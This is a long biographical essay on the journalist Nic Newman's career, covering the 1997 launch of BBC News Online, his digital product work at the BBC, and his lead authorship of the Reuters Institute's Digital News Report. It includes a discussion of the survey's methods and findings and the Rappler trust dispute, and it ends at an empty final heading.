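# Nic Newman's career, from BBC News Online to the Reuters Institute

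## Early journalism and the launch of BBC News Online, 1997 to 2001

Nic Newman is a British journalist and digital strategist. He was on the team that launched BBC News Online on 4 November 1997, and he ran its international coverage until 2001. He then moved from editing into product development, which means deciding what a website, app or video player should do and leading the team that builds it. After leaving the BBC in 2010, he worked mainly with the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford, where he was lead author of the Digital News Report, an annual international survey of how people get news.

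The outline below combines two University of Oxford profiles, the current *Mr Nic Newman* and the older *Nic Newman*, with a speaker biography from Advertising Week.

| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| Before 1997 | Journalist (employers and subjects not on record) |
| 1997 to 2001 | World Editor, BBC News Online |
| 2001 to 2010 | Head of Product Development, then Future Media Controller, BBC News |
| 2012 to 2025 | Lead author, Digital News Report, Reuters Institute |
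| Currently | Senior Research Associate, Reuters Institute, and author of a yearly report on media and technology trends |

The first row is short because the biographies give little detail about his early career. According to the University of Oxford, he spent 20 years as a journalist, "mainly at the BBC", before the Reuters Institute. Counting back from 2010 puts the start of his career at about 1990, but it is unclear what he did in the six or seven years before the website launched.

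More biographies cover the years from 1997, but they add little evidence. Everyone TV's *2024 Speakers* (2024) and Nordiske Mediedager's *Nic Newman*, both written for conferences, call him a "founding member", as do Oxford and Advertising Week, and whole phrases recur across them. Newman or his office probably supplied the wording, so it is better to treat the biographies as one source and look at what other people remember of how the site began.

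### Taking the news site out of the ICL deal

The BBC's main income is the licence fee, a yearly charge on British households that watch television. In 1996 its managers did not expect to spend that money on a news website. According to The Register's *Scoop! The inside story of the news website that saved the BBC*, the corporation signed a deal that summer with the computer company Fujitsu ICL. For £50 million the company got the right to use BBC material and to build the BBC's websites, including a news service, which advertising would fund. John Birt, then director general, told The Register that he and his colleagues had seen the internet as an extension of publishing. Responsibility for it therefore went to BBC Worldwide, the corporation's commercial arm, which handled publishing.

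Birt changed his mind when Jeremy Mayhew, the executive who had made the ICL deal, showed him a prototype of the news site. Some sixteen years later, he recalled realising in half a second that the BBC could not put out such a service with advertisements on it. Thorsen (2009), in *News, Citizenship and the Internet*, a doctoral thesis on the site, also attributes the change to the unexpected popularity of a small site about the government's budget that the BBC had put up in November 1996. Birt pulled news and sport out of the ICL deal the next month.

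Nothing in the BBC's royal charter allowed it to publish web pages, but Birt went ahead with the site without asking the government first, because a formal application would have taken months. The responsible ministry later granted a one-year trial and confirmed it when the year was up. Birt's decision meant that the journalists had no need to make money.

### Fourteen weeks

Bob Eggington, a BBC news editor, resisted getting involved until Jenny Abramsky, who ran the BBC's continuous news services, persuaded him to become project director. He started in May 1997. "There was no budget, no specification, no staff and no deadline," he recalled in Press Gazette's *In the front line, online* (2007). He chose 2 November as the launch date more or less arbitrarily, because he thought only an ambitious target would give the project momentum. He also secured a direct line to Abramsky and to Tony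 Hall, the director of news, which kept the rest of the BBC's management at a distance.

Eggington had an editorial team of about 20 and a technical team of six after what he called frantic recruiting. If Newman was a founding member in the strict sense, he was one of those 20 or so. The editor was Mike Smartt, a former television correspondent who had just worked on the BBC's site for the 1997 general election. Smartt told the trade site journalism.co.uk, in the interview *Mike Smartt, BBC Online*, that he had once been the only person in BBC News working on new media.

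The hardest job was building the publishing system, the software that turns the stories journalists type into web pages. Eggington hired Matthew Karas from News International, the newspaper group, to build it. Karas arrived in July and said the work would take four people one year, but Eggington gave him 14 weeks.

Thorsen gives the system a different origin, drawing on the recollections of the BBC engineer Brandon Butterworth. In this account, BBC staff built the first version in three days for the election site in March 1997, and it evolved from there. The early software took live feeds of election data and of Ceefax, the BBC's text service for television sets, and made a page for each constituency and candidate. These pages made up most of the site's 8,000 or so. Both accounts could be right, because converting a feed is a much smaller task than building a tool for a newsroom to write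 in. Karas's team may have replaced or greatly extended the software Butterworth remembered. Butterworth led the BBC's early technical work on the web and Eggington hired Karas, so each man was describing the part he knew best.

While the new team worked, a separate small group ran a stopgap site called Politics 97, edited by Nigel Charters, which carried stories from 1 May 1997 onwards. A single page credited all its staff, a practice that *Politics 97 on BBC.co.uk* (2005) attributes to the broadcasting outlook of the people making early BBC web pages.

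On 31 August, Diana, Princess of Wales, died in a car crash. BBC staff built a tribute site overnight and published every one of the estimated 7,500 emails it drew. Thorsen treats this as the event that finally justified the investment in BBC News Online, and Butterworth remembered that the response had convinced everyone by 10 September. But it cannot have started the project, because Karas's fourteen-week countdown to 2 November had begun in late July. More likely, the response persuaded management to fund properly a project it had only tolerated. Butterworth recalled getting "a small bucket of cash" and instructions to do whatever the job needed.

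Three weeks before launch, the team threw out the original design because Smartt and his colleagues found that its pages would take hours to load over a dial-up connection. The site opened on 4 November, two days late, with a press conference in an internet café in Soho. In The Guardian, Simon Waldman called the site a big news database and complained that it looked like one. Eggington later called him the most perceptive of the newspaper critics.

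The 14-week schedule led to six months of technical instability. The Register reported that the site crashed several times a day at first, while its readership doubled every month. Thorsen puts page impressions, the number of pages readers opened, at 8.17 million for March 1998. Eggington says he left after two years, by which time the staff had grown to 120.

### Writing for the page, and the World Editor's job

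The BBC had correspondents all over the world and more sound and video than any newspaper. It lacked people who could write news for readers. Eggington had thought the team might adapt broadcast scripts, but soon found that it had to write everything specifically for the web.

He does not explain why, but a television script is hard to turn into an article because the reporter writes it to be heard alongside pictures. The presenter's introduction often holds the basic facts, an interviewee's recorded answer supplies the middle of the argument, and the film shows what an article would have to describe. The words that remain do not make an article. Ceefax journalists did write text to be read, and the site used their copy, but a Ceefax page held very little text. Thorsen notes that the website even inherited Ceefax's limits on headline length.

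The journalists only had to write, and Smartt told The Register that it became a sackable offence for them to use HTML, the code that tells a browser how to lay out a page. Thorsen quotes a recollection in which Smartt compared the site to a newspaper for readers in Britain and abroad that never stopped updating and also carried the pick of the BBC's television and radio.

Newman led the site's international coverage as World Editor. His biographies give no further detail about the job, and no job description from the time has turned up. The title does not refer to the site's World Edition, a separate version for readers abroad that the BBC launched only in 2002. Smartt was responsible for everything on the site, so the World Editor was presumably accountable to him for deciding which foreign stories to run, how much space to give them, and who would turn the BBC's reporting into text.

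At first the site's international coverage must have relied mostly on other people's reporting. The Register credits feeds from the World Service, the BBC's international radio network, with giving the site its global feel. The site had no reporter of its own outside Britain until October 1998, when Kevin Anderson took up a post in Washington.

In 1999 an independent panel reviewed how the BBC should be funded. One argument for putting advertisements on the site was that many of its visitors lived abroad and paid no licence fee. The panel rejected the idea and expected the BBC's websites to become a core part of its public service. Newman ran the site's foreign news pages, which most obviously raised the question of whether the site was for licence-fee payers or readers abroad, though it is unknown how many of the overseas visitors came for those pages.

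The big foreign stories of Newman's tenure as World Editor included the impeachment of President Clinton in December 1998 and the war in Kosovo, for which the BBC won a prize at an online journalism conference in July 2000. After the Taiwan earthquake of September 1999, victims and people looking for relatives flooded the site with emails. Newman would have been involved in all of this coverage, but his specific role is harder to establish. The Online News Association's *Steve Herrmann* (2013) credits Herrmann, who joined the site just after launch and later succeeded Newman as World Editor, with the special reports on major world stories, which made early use of graphics and multimedia. That source is also a speaker biography, with the same weakness as Newman's own.

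Newman is also not mentioned in the passages about the site's founding and early years in Press Gazette, Thorsen's timeline and The Register. Eggington, writing in Press Gazette, names Abramsky, Karas and Smartt. Thorsen's timeline links five people to the launch, including Smartt, Eggington and Matt Jones, who was responsible for the original design. The Register, which covers the founding decisions and the years after launch, adds others, including Dave Brewer, the managing editor who saw smoke from the Ladbroke Grove train crash out of the office window and put a photograph online.

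This should not count heavily against him. Accounts of a launch tend to feature the people who won approval for it and the people who made the technology work, and an editor's daily work on foreign news produces few anecdotes. But it does mean that credit for the decision to build the site, its organisation and its technology goes to other people, and that the case for Newman's importance in 1997 rests on his job title.

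### The 2000 election

In *The passing of BBC News Interactive and integration*, written after eight years at the BBC, Kevin Anderson (2007) recalled that "Nick Newman", almost certainly Nic Newman, had the idea of letting the site's users set the agenda for its coverage of the 2000 American presidential election. This is the only idea that a colleague attributes to Newman by name.

In the BBC's Election Challenge, visitors to the website sent in questions, and Anderson and Tom Carver flew around the United States to answer them. They covered 6,500 miles in six days with web conferencing equipment, a small digital video camera and a portable satellite dish, and made one live webcast a day. This was ambitious in 2000, when most home internet connections still ran over a telephone line.

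The BBC had invited its online readers to contribute before. The 1997 election site had taken questions for politicians, although only five politicians and the head of the BBC's political research unit ever answered any. Eggington had learned from the Diana emails, in what he called "a huge revelation", that readers wanted to read one another. Newman seems to have added a way for readers' questions to influence the reporting, since in 2000 readers could help decide what two journalists would go and find out.

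Anderson is a fairly good witness on this point because he made the trip himself and could have kept the credit. But he was writing seven years later, in a lament for a newsroom he thought the BBC was dismantling, and he gives the idea only one admiring sentence. He does not explain how the BBC chose among the questions, how many people sent them or how many watched, so it is hard to tell how far users set the agenda.

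The 2000 US election brought BBC News Online a record number of visits, which stood until the British general election of June 2001. The disputed result, which took over a month to resolve, probably drew visitors more than the Election Challenge did. The political scientist Stephen Coleman concluded from the 2001 election that people go to the web for breaking news and for information about their own constituency, and there is no obvious reason why the American election should have been different.

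Newman gave up the World Editor's post soon afterwards. The GEN News Summit's *Steve Herrmann* (2013) says Herrmann became editor of the whole site in January 2006 after five years as World Editor, which puts the handover at about the start of 2001. This fits the dates in Oxford's older profile. The current profile gives "five years" of international coverage, but the time from the summer of 1997, when Eggington was recruiting, to early 2001 is closer to three and a half years. Newman may have been counting calendar years.

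## Digital products at BBC News, 2001 to 2010

Newman then became Head of Product Development for BBC News, moving from choosing foreign stories to shaping the site that published them. In a 2012 interview with the marketing site Futurelab, he said that a product manager keeps running a product after launch, unlike project managers, who "flit from task to task". He compared the job to running a football team, which involves answering for results and dealing with "difficult characters in the boardroom and on the pitch".

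*The State of Product Management* (Newman, 2011), a report that the BBC commissioned after Newman left, found that media companies' understanding of the product manager's role was "patchy at best" and that product managers were still fighting editors, designers and technologists for control. Newman was probably speaking from experience. Even in January 2011, the BBC executive Erik Huggers admitted that "products" was not a common term at the corporation (informitv, *BBC cuts slash online to focus on products*, 2011).

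That may be why the sources give different titles for Newman. The older University of Oxford profile lists him as Head of Product Development, and Everyone TV lists him as Head of Product and Engineering. He later became a controller, a senior BBC manager, in Future Media and Technology, the division that ran the corporation's websites, mobile services and interactive television. The date of his promotion is uncertain because Advertising Week does not date the two posts separately. He was a controller by 13 November 2008, when Advanced Television's *BBC Future shuffle* (2008) reported that Huggers, the division's director, was moving several executives and that Newman "remains journalism and digital distribution controller".

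As controller, Newman led the teams that built digital services for News, Sport, Weather and the BBC's local sites. Some headlines of the time gave the impression that he also controlled the journalism, but the website's editors decided what it published. Any new feature needed both their agreement and his teams' work, so it is hard to divide the credit.

### Blogs

According to Oxford's profile, Newman "helped introduce innovations such as blogs, podcasting and on-demand video". Everyone TV also lists mobile apps. A claim that he "helped" is hard to disprove, but records of the dates and other people involved in most of these products narrow down what he could have contributed.

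Hermida, a journalist who had spent 16 years at the BBC, gives the fullest account of the blogs in his 2008 study, *The BBC goes blogging*. The BBC was late to start blogging. Its news site called a political column a weblog in 2001, and Kevin Anderson wrote something close to a blog during the American election of 2004, but readers could not comment on posts as they could elsewhere. This was partly because of the publishing system, and editors also worried about putting readers' contributions next to BBC reporting. In July 2005 Pete Clifton, then the site's editor, banned the word "blog" from the site. He wrote that the BBC had "looked pretty dumb" by using the word for things that were not blogs.

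Anderson then wrote an internal report recommending a few real blogs, and Clifton publicly promised a blog explaining editorial decisions. Nick Robinson, who covered politics, started the first official BBC blog in December 2005. The Editors, where people running BBC news programmes answered criticism, followed in May 2006. The BBC had 43 blogs within a year of Robinson's first post, and monthly visits to them rose from under one million in April 2006 to more than seven million in October 2007.

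Hermida also mentions Rachel Nixon, who wrote a guide for correspondents, and Lucy Hooberman and Ben Metcalfe, who worked on the network that hosted the blogs. He does not credit Newman. Hermida knew the BBC well, so the omission matters somewhat, but he was studying how blogging fitted journalists' values and got most of his testimony from editors. Someone in charge of products would have been more concerned with the software.

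The software had a poor record. At times the blogs' database server ran at full capacity, and spam reached 50,000 comments a week. One programme, World Have Your Say, gave up on the BBC's system and moved its blog to an outside host. It is unclear how much of this was Newman's responsibility, since the network served the whole BBC. His most likely contribution was getting workable tools for News after Anderson, Clifton and Robinson had made the case for blogging.

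### Video, podcasts, live pages and apps

The news site had offered on-demand video since its launch in 1997, four years before Newman moved into product development. Readers used to open it in a separate player through a link beside the story, but on average only 2% followed the link. In 2007, during Newman's time in product development, the BBC tried putting the video at the top of the story itself, using Adobe's Flash software, and between 25% and 40% of readers played it. Clifton and Steve Herrmann, the site's editor by then, gave these figures to Thurman and Lupton for *Convergence calls* (2008).

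The comparison probably overstates the new format's advantage a little, because editors are likely to have put their better clips in the most prominent place. Such selection would have to be very strong to explain a tenfold rise, though. Clifton admitted that much of the older video had come from the television bulletins and had often served little purpose. Putting a player inside an article is typical product work, so Newman's team very likely had a part in it, and the biographies would be more accurate if they credited him with embedded video.

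The podcasting claim has the least evidence. No launch date or colleague's recollection connects Newman with a particular BBC podcast. Most of the British website editors Thurman and Lupton interviewed considered podcasts niche, and several were investing in video instead.

Live pages carry a running commentary on an event as it happens. Hermida recalled that the BBC's first experiment with live blogging was at a conference in London in 2006, where posts were published without an editor checking them. In *The rise of social media and its impact on mainstream journalism* (2009), written while he was still a BBC controller, Newman credits BBC Sport with pioneering the live event page, which mixed the latest action with audience messages. BBC News then adapted it for breaking stories, adding correspondents' comments and labelling facts the BBC had confirmed. Newman ran digital services for several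 departments, including Sport, so he may have had more to do with these pages than he says, depending on whether they began before he took charge of Sport's services.

The first BBC News app came too late for Newman to launch. In a March 2010 speech, which appears in the BBC Internet Blog's *Archives for March 2010*, Huggers promised an iPhone news app for April and a sport app in time for that summer's football World Cup. By the end of the month, the BBC Trust, the independent body that then oversaw the corporation, had decided to re-examine the plans, and Newman's departure was already public. He may well have overseen some of the app's development. But the BBC had offered its online material on mobile phones since 2000, so the app was a new way to reach an existing service.

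### The newspapers' complaint

Newspapers had reason to fear whatever Newman's teams built, because they were losing print readers and needed to sell advertisements online, while the BBC's website did not have to earn money. Video looked like their best chance of earning money online. Steve Purcell, editor of the Mirror's website, told Thurman and Lupton in 2007 that advertisements sold with video were much more profitable than other online advertising. The Guardian was investing £15 million in its websites, partly for video, and the local publisher Trinity Mirror was rebuilding its regional sites with video on their front pages.

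The BBC then proposed a network of local online video, which newspaper groups attacked as a publicly funded rival that would crowd them out. The Trust rejected the plan in November 2008. A former BBC journalist, writing in LCC Journalism's *BBC v Local Papers*, later complained that the newspapers had won by promising their own local video services, which they never provided. "Never" is too strong, since the whole editorial staff of the Lancashire Evening Post was already making video and online stories in 2007, but the complaint may be fair to the industry as a whole.

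In July 2009 the BBC announced plans to supply its news video to the Daily Mail, the Daily Telegraph, The Independent and The Guardian. News International, the owner of The Times and The Sun, rejected the offer, and the Press Association, Britain's national news agency, questioned it. The agency sold video to newspaper websites itself, and could lose business if the BBC supplied them for free. The Sun's site had been one of its customers in 2007.

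The next month, according to Press Gazette's *BBC journalism controller* (2009), Newman said categorically that the BBC would make no new editorial launches in the immediate future. He also announced that a redesigned news site would appear early in 2010, with a "ramping-up" of links to other sites. Such links cost the BBC very little and send readers to newspaper sites, which can show them advertisements.

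The promise on launches was a small concession, because "immediate future" set no date and the BBC had little money for launches anyway. Informitv reported that the BBC's online service had overspent its £74 million budget by £36 million in 2007–08, and Advanced Television had interpreted the 2008 reshuffle as partly a response to the overspend. The links were a more useful concession. In its March 2010 strategy review, the BBC aimed to double the visits it sent to other sites from 10 million to 20 million a month by 2013. Neither measure addressed the newspapers' main complaint, the amount of free news that the BBC already published.

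### The social media editor

The BBC was also receiving far more material from its audience than it had at the time of the Diana tribute site. A team of 23 people, known as the user-generated content hub, checked what came in and passed the best of it to programmes. By Newman's account, it handled over 10,000 emailed comments, 1,000 photographs and up to 100 video clips in an average week. Twitter made checking harder. During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, the BBC republished an unsubstantiated report circulating on Twitter, and Herrmann had to answer the complaints. Newman noted in September 2009 that the BBC still had no social media editor, while other news organisations were appointing them.

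A month later, the BBC decided to create the post. *BBC creates social media editor role* (Neale, 2009) quotes Newman's reasons but misspells his name as "Nick Newman", as Anderson had. He said the editor would coordinate good practice and that the appointment was "the best way to understand what works". The job was to change how BBC News worked, because some of its staff already scanned social networks for stories, as Newman confirmed in journalism.co.uk's *PDA* (2009).

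In November the BBC gave the post to Alex Gubbay, the interactive sports news editor, who was to start in January 2010. He would run the hub, coordinate reporters' use of social media and help develop new ways for audiences to comment on the news. The BBC offered the job as a twelve-month attachment and paid for it from existing newsroom budgets, in the spirit of Newman's August promise. The post outlasted the trial year. When Gubbay left for the local newspaper publisher Johnston Press, Chris Hamilton succeeded him, as journalism.co.uk reported in *Chris Hamilton appointed social media editor for BBC News*.

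Newman explained the decision in public, but the editor belonged to the newsroom, not to his division. Richard Sambrook, the head of global news, was another senior advocate of social media, described in Newman's own paper as "a great evangelist" for it. Oxford's statement that Newman played "an important part" in the BBC's social media strategies and guidelines is plausible on this evidence, and is consistent with Sambrook and the editors having played a part too.

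### The March 2010 reorganisation

By early 2010 Huggers thought the BBC's website had sprawled. It had about 400 top-level directories, the main sections into which its web addresses were divided, and he proposed to halve that number and cut spending by 25%. "We need to do fewer things better," he wrote on the BBC Internet Blog on 29 March. He named News as one of the products that already worked well, so he seems to have been content with the site Newman's teams had built.

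Two days later the same blog quoted a headline from the trade site paidContent, "BBC Online Reorg: Kumar, Newman Out, Huggers' Memo". Seetha Kumar was controller of the whole BBC website. Broadcast's *BBC unveils FM&T shake-up* called the division's restructuring radical and reported that it created a powerful new post, director of digital media, as Newman and Kumar left. Anthony Rose, another controller from the 2008 reshuffle, moved to Project Canvas, a joint venture to bring internet video to television sets.

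Three senior people were leaving their posts at once, so Huggers was probably replacing a layer of management, and Newman's departure need not reflect on his work. Kumar's job had been new when she took it, as journalism.co.uk reported in *BBC appoints Seetha Kumar as website controller*. It is unclear whether Newman chose to go, and whether the new director took over his duties or shared them among more junior managers. He left quickly. He spoke to journalists in Oxford on 28 April, and *Former BBC Future Media chief talks about the challenges for media organisations* (Alejandro, 2010) already described him as a former controller.

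The redesign he had announced for early 2010 was live by July. In October 2009 the BBC had denied planning a "radical overhaul" and called the project a refresh, which understated the technical work involved. John O'Donovan, the division's chief technical architect for journalism, explained on a BBC blog that the site had moved to new web addresses and to a new version of its publishing system, which had more than 1,200 users. The old version had let users put HTML into their stories, despite Mike Smartt's early ban, and this had made pages inconsistent. In the new version, they dragged ready-made parts, such as a quotation or a video, into place.

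According to the Online News Association, Herrmann became editorial lead for BBC News's digital product development in 2011 while remaining editor of the site. He had earlier succeeded Newman as World Editor, but this time he took over only the editorial side of the work and shared the development with the Future Media division.

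## The Reuters Institute and the Digital News Report, 2009 to 2025

Newman began working with the Reuters Institute at Oxford before he left the BBC. In the summer of 2009 the BBC gave him time for a fellowship there, and he spent about ten weeks on *The rise of social media and its impact on mainstream journalism*. He interviewed managers and journalists at the BBC, the Guardian, the Telegraph, the New York Times and CNN, and studied how news organisations had covered the G20 summit in London and the protests after Iran's election that June.

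Newman found that these organisations were giving up the race to be first with breaking news and trying to be the best at checking it. He did not expect amateurs to replace journalists. He saw a bigger change in how people reached the news, with friends now passing links to one another. He thought social networks could in time bring news sites as many readers as search engines did. This also worried him, because Google had already captured much of the value of news by becoming the gateway to it, and he warned publishers against depending on networks that might one day charge them.

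The forecast about readers held up well at first. Two years later, in a follow-up paper for the Reuters Institute, *Mainstream media and the distribution of news* (2011), he found that social media were beginning to rival search as a way of discovering news in Britain. He was also right about the danger of dependence, though it came in another form. Facebook could hurt publishers without charging them anything, by showing less news. It later cut news to 3% of what people saw in their feeds, according to *Digital News Report 2025* (Newman, Ross Arguedas and colleagues, 2025).

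The 2009 paper ends by describing a "new confidence" in the values of journalism. That may partly reflect whom Newman asked, since his case studies were five large organisations, including his employer, and many of his interviewees ran those organisations' social media work. James Kilner was less enthusiastic in *Social media is like an amplification, like a megaphone* (2009), the Reuters Institute's account of the launch on 30 September. He pointed out that social media brought in more readers but did nothing about falling advertising revenue.

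By Alejandro's account, Newman said in his Oxford talk of 28 April 2010 that the old business models had gone or were going, while publishers were still experimenting with new ones. Publishers also had new competitors, such as the Huffington Post, which the Washington Post now regarded as a rival. News organisations therefore had to learn to use social media when they could least afford to, and he expected newsrooms to merge and reorganise as a result. Journalists in the audience replied that this was already happening to them, and that they now had to file stories for several media at once. Newman was still optimistic because he thought social media complemented traditional journalism, but that argument is about coverage and does not explain who would pay for the journalism.

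The exact dates of his titles at the Institute are hard to establish. Alejandro called him a former Reuters fellow in May 2010. He was a Visiting Fellow in September 2011, a Research Associate in 2012 and a Senior Research Associate by 2025. From at least 2011, he worked as a consultant alongside his Institute roles.

### The first edition and the fourteenth

Data on digital news was plentiful by 2012, but David Levy, the Institute's director, considered much of it "partial, contradictory, or specific to a moment in time". He wanted a survey that would put the same questions to people in several countries every year. The Pew Research Center already did something similar in the United States, as did the Oxford Internet Institute in Britain. In the foreword to the first Digital News Report (Reuters Institute, 2012), Levy thanked Newman for launching the survey and seeing it through.

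Newman's title on that edition was editor. "Lead author" seems to have come later, although *Digital News Report 2026* (Egan, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses it for him on all of the first 14 editions. The change of title fits how the first report was produced. According to the Reuters Institute's *Authorship and Research Acknowledgements for the 2012 Digital News Report* (2012), the polling company YouGov helped to design the questionnaire and analyse the answers, and two outside contributors wrote some of the sections.

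| | 2012 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | UK, US, France, Germany and Denmark | 48 markets on six continents |
| Respondents | 5,970, plus 314 extra tablet owners in the UK | Almost 100,000 |
| Supporters | Ofcom (the UK media regulator), the BBC, City University London and YouGov, with money, advice or analysis | Google News Initiative as main sponsor, with BBC News, Ofcom, YouTube, the Reuters news agency and more than a dozen others |
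| Authors | Newman as editor, with sections by Steve Schifferes (City University) and Lucy Stewart (BBC) | Newman, with Amy Ross Arguedas, Craig Robertson, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher |

Most of the survey's growth came in the first eight years. It covered ten countries in 2014, and YouGov's *The Digital News Report 2020* (2021) reported 40 markets and 80,000 respondents.

Some of the supporters, including the BBC and Google, have an interest in the results. In 2012 the BBC's news site, which Newman had helped to build, reached 58% of British respondents each week, while its nearest rivals reached 15%. Google gave nearly £5 million over three years, according to Index on Censorship's *Maria Ressa* (2023), and owns YouTube, whose importance as a news source the survey measures every year. The Institute has published its data since the first edition, so outsiders can check the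 figures, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a sponsor had influenced the choice of questions.

According to the Reuters Institute's *Jim Egan will be the lead author*, the lead author manages the project and presents the results at conferences, in interviews and in private meetings with news executives. Newman also wrote the 2025 executive summary, so he had a large say in which of the survey's figures became its main findings. Fletcher, the Institute's director of research, worked with him on the project. Nielsen, a professor who directed the Institute before leaving Oxford in 2024, was a co-author and defended the report in public. The credits do not show who did which part of the statistical analysis.

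The country partners are mostly academics and journalists. They help develop the questions and interpret the answers, and they write many of the pages on individual countries. Some also publish their own national reports. Levy, who commissioned the first edition as director, edited country pages for the fourteenth.

### What 2,000 respondents can show

YouGov interviews about 2,000 people in each market through online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. In 2014 its British panel had more than 400,000 members, who commonly received 50p per survey, as YouGov's David Eastbury explained for the Reuters Institute.

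YouGov fills quotas from the panel so that the sample has the right proportions of men and women, age groups and regions. In most markets it also sets quotas for education, and in about a third of them for how people voted. It then weights the answers to correct for any imbalances that remain. If people over 55 made up 40% of a country's adults but only 32% of the sample, for example, each of their answers would count 1.25 times.

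Suppose half of the 2,000 respondents in one country say they watch television news. If YouGov had picked them at random from the whole population, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000), or about 2.2 percentage points either way. This means 95 out of 100 such samples would give a result within 2.2 points of the true figure.

That margin of error does not strictly apply to a panel, because the formula assumes that everyone in the population had the same chance of selection, and people who never joined the panel had none. Those who did join may differ from others of the same age, sex and region, and Eastbury acknowledged that panel members can be better educated and heavier users of the internet. A larger sample would not help, because it would contain more of the same kind of people.

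In defence, Eastbury cited a comparison by University of Essex researchers, who found that a YouGov sample and a random face-to-face sample gave very similar results in a study of the 2005 British election. That is good evidence about voting but weaker evidence about news habits, which are related to how much time people spend online.

The Institute does not publish a conventional margin of error. It treats differences of two points or less as not meaningful, which is slightly too lenient for year-to-year changes in a single country. Because both years' samples can be off, the margin on the change would be about 3.1 points even with random sampling, so a three-point rise could be due to chance.

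The panels miss the most people in countries where few are online. In 2025 internet access was 35% in Kenya, 39% in Nigeria and 56% in India. The Institute describes its samples there as representative only of younger English speakers, and it surveyed nobody over 50 in Kenya or Nigeria. The 2025 foreword correctly states that the 48 markets hold more than half the world's population, but that count includes all 1.4 billion Indians, most of whom the survey could not reach.

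Comparisons with the first edition also need some care. Until 2021, YouGov screened out anyone who had not followed any news in the past month. Newman and his colleagues put this group at 2–3% of the sample in an average market. But in Britain in 2012 it was 18%, according to the Reuters Institute's *Survey Methodology for the 2012 Digital News Report* (2012), so the early British figures leave out many people with little interest in news.

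### Platforms, payment and chatbots

The shift to social media and video platforms was the main theme of Newman's last executive summary. It was clearest in the United States:

| Used for news in the past week, US | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 72% | 50% |
| News websites and apps | 69% | 48% |
| Print | 47% | 14% |
| Social media and video networks | 27% | 54% |

These changes are far too large for sampling error to explain. But the timing of the 2025 survey may have exaggerated the last figure a little, because YouGov interviewed Americans in the weeks around Donald Trump's second inauguration. The share using X (formerly Twitter) for news rose eight points to 23% that year and fell seven points the next.

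Other countries moved more slowly. The share of people who called social media their main source of news hardly changed in Denmark or Japan. Across all 48 markets, social and video networks took the lead only in 2026, with 54% against 52% for television and 51% for news sites, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). This was mainly because television and news sites had each lost 12 or 13 percentage points since 2020, while the use of social and video networks for news had stayed roughly level.

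People who get news from YouTube or Facebook may be watching the BBC there, so Newman's team asked users of each network whom they paid most attention to. In 2025 creators and personalities drew more attention than traditional media on TikTok, but not on Facebook. Across all markets, 44% of people aged 18 to 24 named social and video networks as their main source of news. The complementary relationship that Newman described in 2010 looks less secure on these figures, at least among the young.

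The survey's findings on paying for news have been discouraging. The Reuters Institute's *Executive Summary and Key Findings of the 2012 Report* (2012) reports that only 4% of British respondents had ever paid for digital news, compared with 9% in the United States and 12% in Denmark. By 2020 the figure was 7% in Britain, 20% in the United States and 42% in Norway. The American and Norwegian figures were the same in 2025, when the average across 20 richer countries was 18%.

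The early growth was probably larger than these numbers show, because the earlier question asked whether people had ever paid, while the later one asks only about the past year. However, the 2026 edition's breakdown shows that some "payers" get their access free with another service, such as broadband, or have someone else pay for it. Either way, growth had stalled by Newman's last edition, and the average slipped to 17% in 2026.

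In 2025 the team asked for the first time about AI chatbots as a source of news. It found that 7% of respondents, and 15% of those under 25, used them for news each week. Respondents expected AI to make news cheaper to produce but less trustworthy.

The following year's figure was 10%. A three-point rise in a sample of almost 100,000 is very unlikely to be chance, but the change varied widely between countries. Use doubled in South Korea, to 14%, and in Greece, to 12%. It did not grow in the United States, France, Germany or Britain, and Britain had the lowest figure of any market, at 4%. Panel members tend to be heavy internet users, so the true figures may be lower. But the 2026 question covered only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, not the AI-written summaries that people also read at the top of search results, so the 10% is a poor guide to how many people get news from AI in any form.

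### Maria Ressa's objection

The survey also measures trust in particular news brands. In the Philippines in 2023, more respondents trusted Rappler, the news site led by the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, than distrusted it (47% to 33%). A column in The Manila Times (2023) noted that Rappler had the lowest trust and the highest distrust of the 15 brands listed.

Ressa was then appealing against a conviction for "cyberlibel" and facing several other cases brought by the authorities. She had resigned from the Institute's advisory board in 2022, which became public in June 2023. She argued that the government and its "propaganda machine" were using Oxford's name against Rappler, and that the research took too little account of official disinformation. Better warnings would not have satisfied her, because she thought "the flaw is in the study itself". Emily Bell, who directs a journalism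 research centre at Columbia University, agreed that a study relying only on audiences' views could give a distorted picture in countries with weak protection for the press.

Nielsen replied for the Institute. He had already written on its site in 2022 that it was "false and misleading" to call Rappler the country's least trusted outlet, and pointed out that every country page warned against treating the scores as a list of the most trusted brands. He interpreted Rappler's low score as a "cost of courage" in holding powerful people to account. In *How we approached the Digital News Report 2023*, Nielsen (2023) apologised for the abuse of the research but stood by the method. He wrote that Oxford's research code forbids leaving out inconvenient data, and that the Institute had refused similar demands from other organisations, including some of the state-controlled broadcasters and partisan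 outlets it covers. The Institute had, however, made its disclaimers more prominent and added press freedom rankings to the country pages.

The two sides agreed on more than their quarrel suggests. Yvonne Chua, who wrote the Philippine page, said in an interview reported by Rappler (2023) that attacks on news organisations went together with low trust scores. If so, Rappler's score partly measures how hard politicians have attacked it. The two sides mainly disagreed over whether the Institute should publish such scores when the attackers can use them.

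Disclaimers are a weak answer to that, because the warning in the 2022 edition had not stopped people from using the scores as a ranking. Nielsen's argument about consistency is stronger, because an institute that dropped Rappler's score as a favour would struggle to refuse a state broadcaster. The institute could have withheld the scores of every brand in countries where the government persecutes journalists, which would have favoured no one. But that would have hidden one of the survey's more useful results, that many state-controlled broadcasters have large audiences who do not trust them.

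Newman was lead author of both editions, but the Institute's published replies came from Nielsen, who as director was responsible for its policy.

### Handing over to Jim Egan

Before the 2025 edition came out on 17 June, the Institute chose Jim Egan as the next lead author. Egan had run BBC Global News from 2012 to 2020 and had earlier been strategy director at Ofcom. Like Newman, he was a former BBC manager and not an academic, which suits a job that involves explaining survey results to news executives while trained researchers handle much of the analysis. He worked with Newman on the 2025 edition and took over that autumn.

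Newman stayed on as a Senior Research Associate and wrote the chapter on news creators for Egan's first edition, in 2026. He had described the growing audiences of these independent personalities in his last executive summary.

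## Annual forecasts, consultancy and conference work

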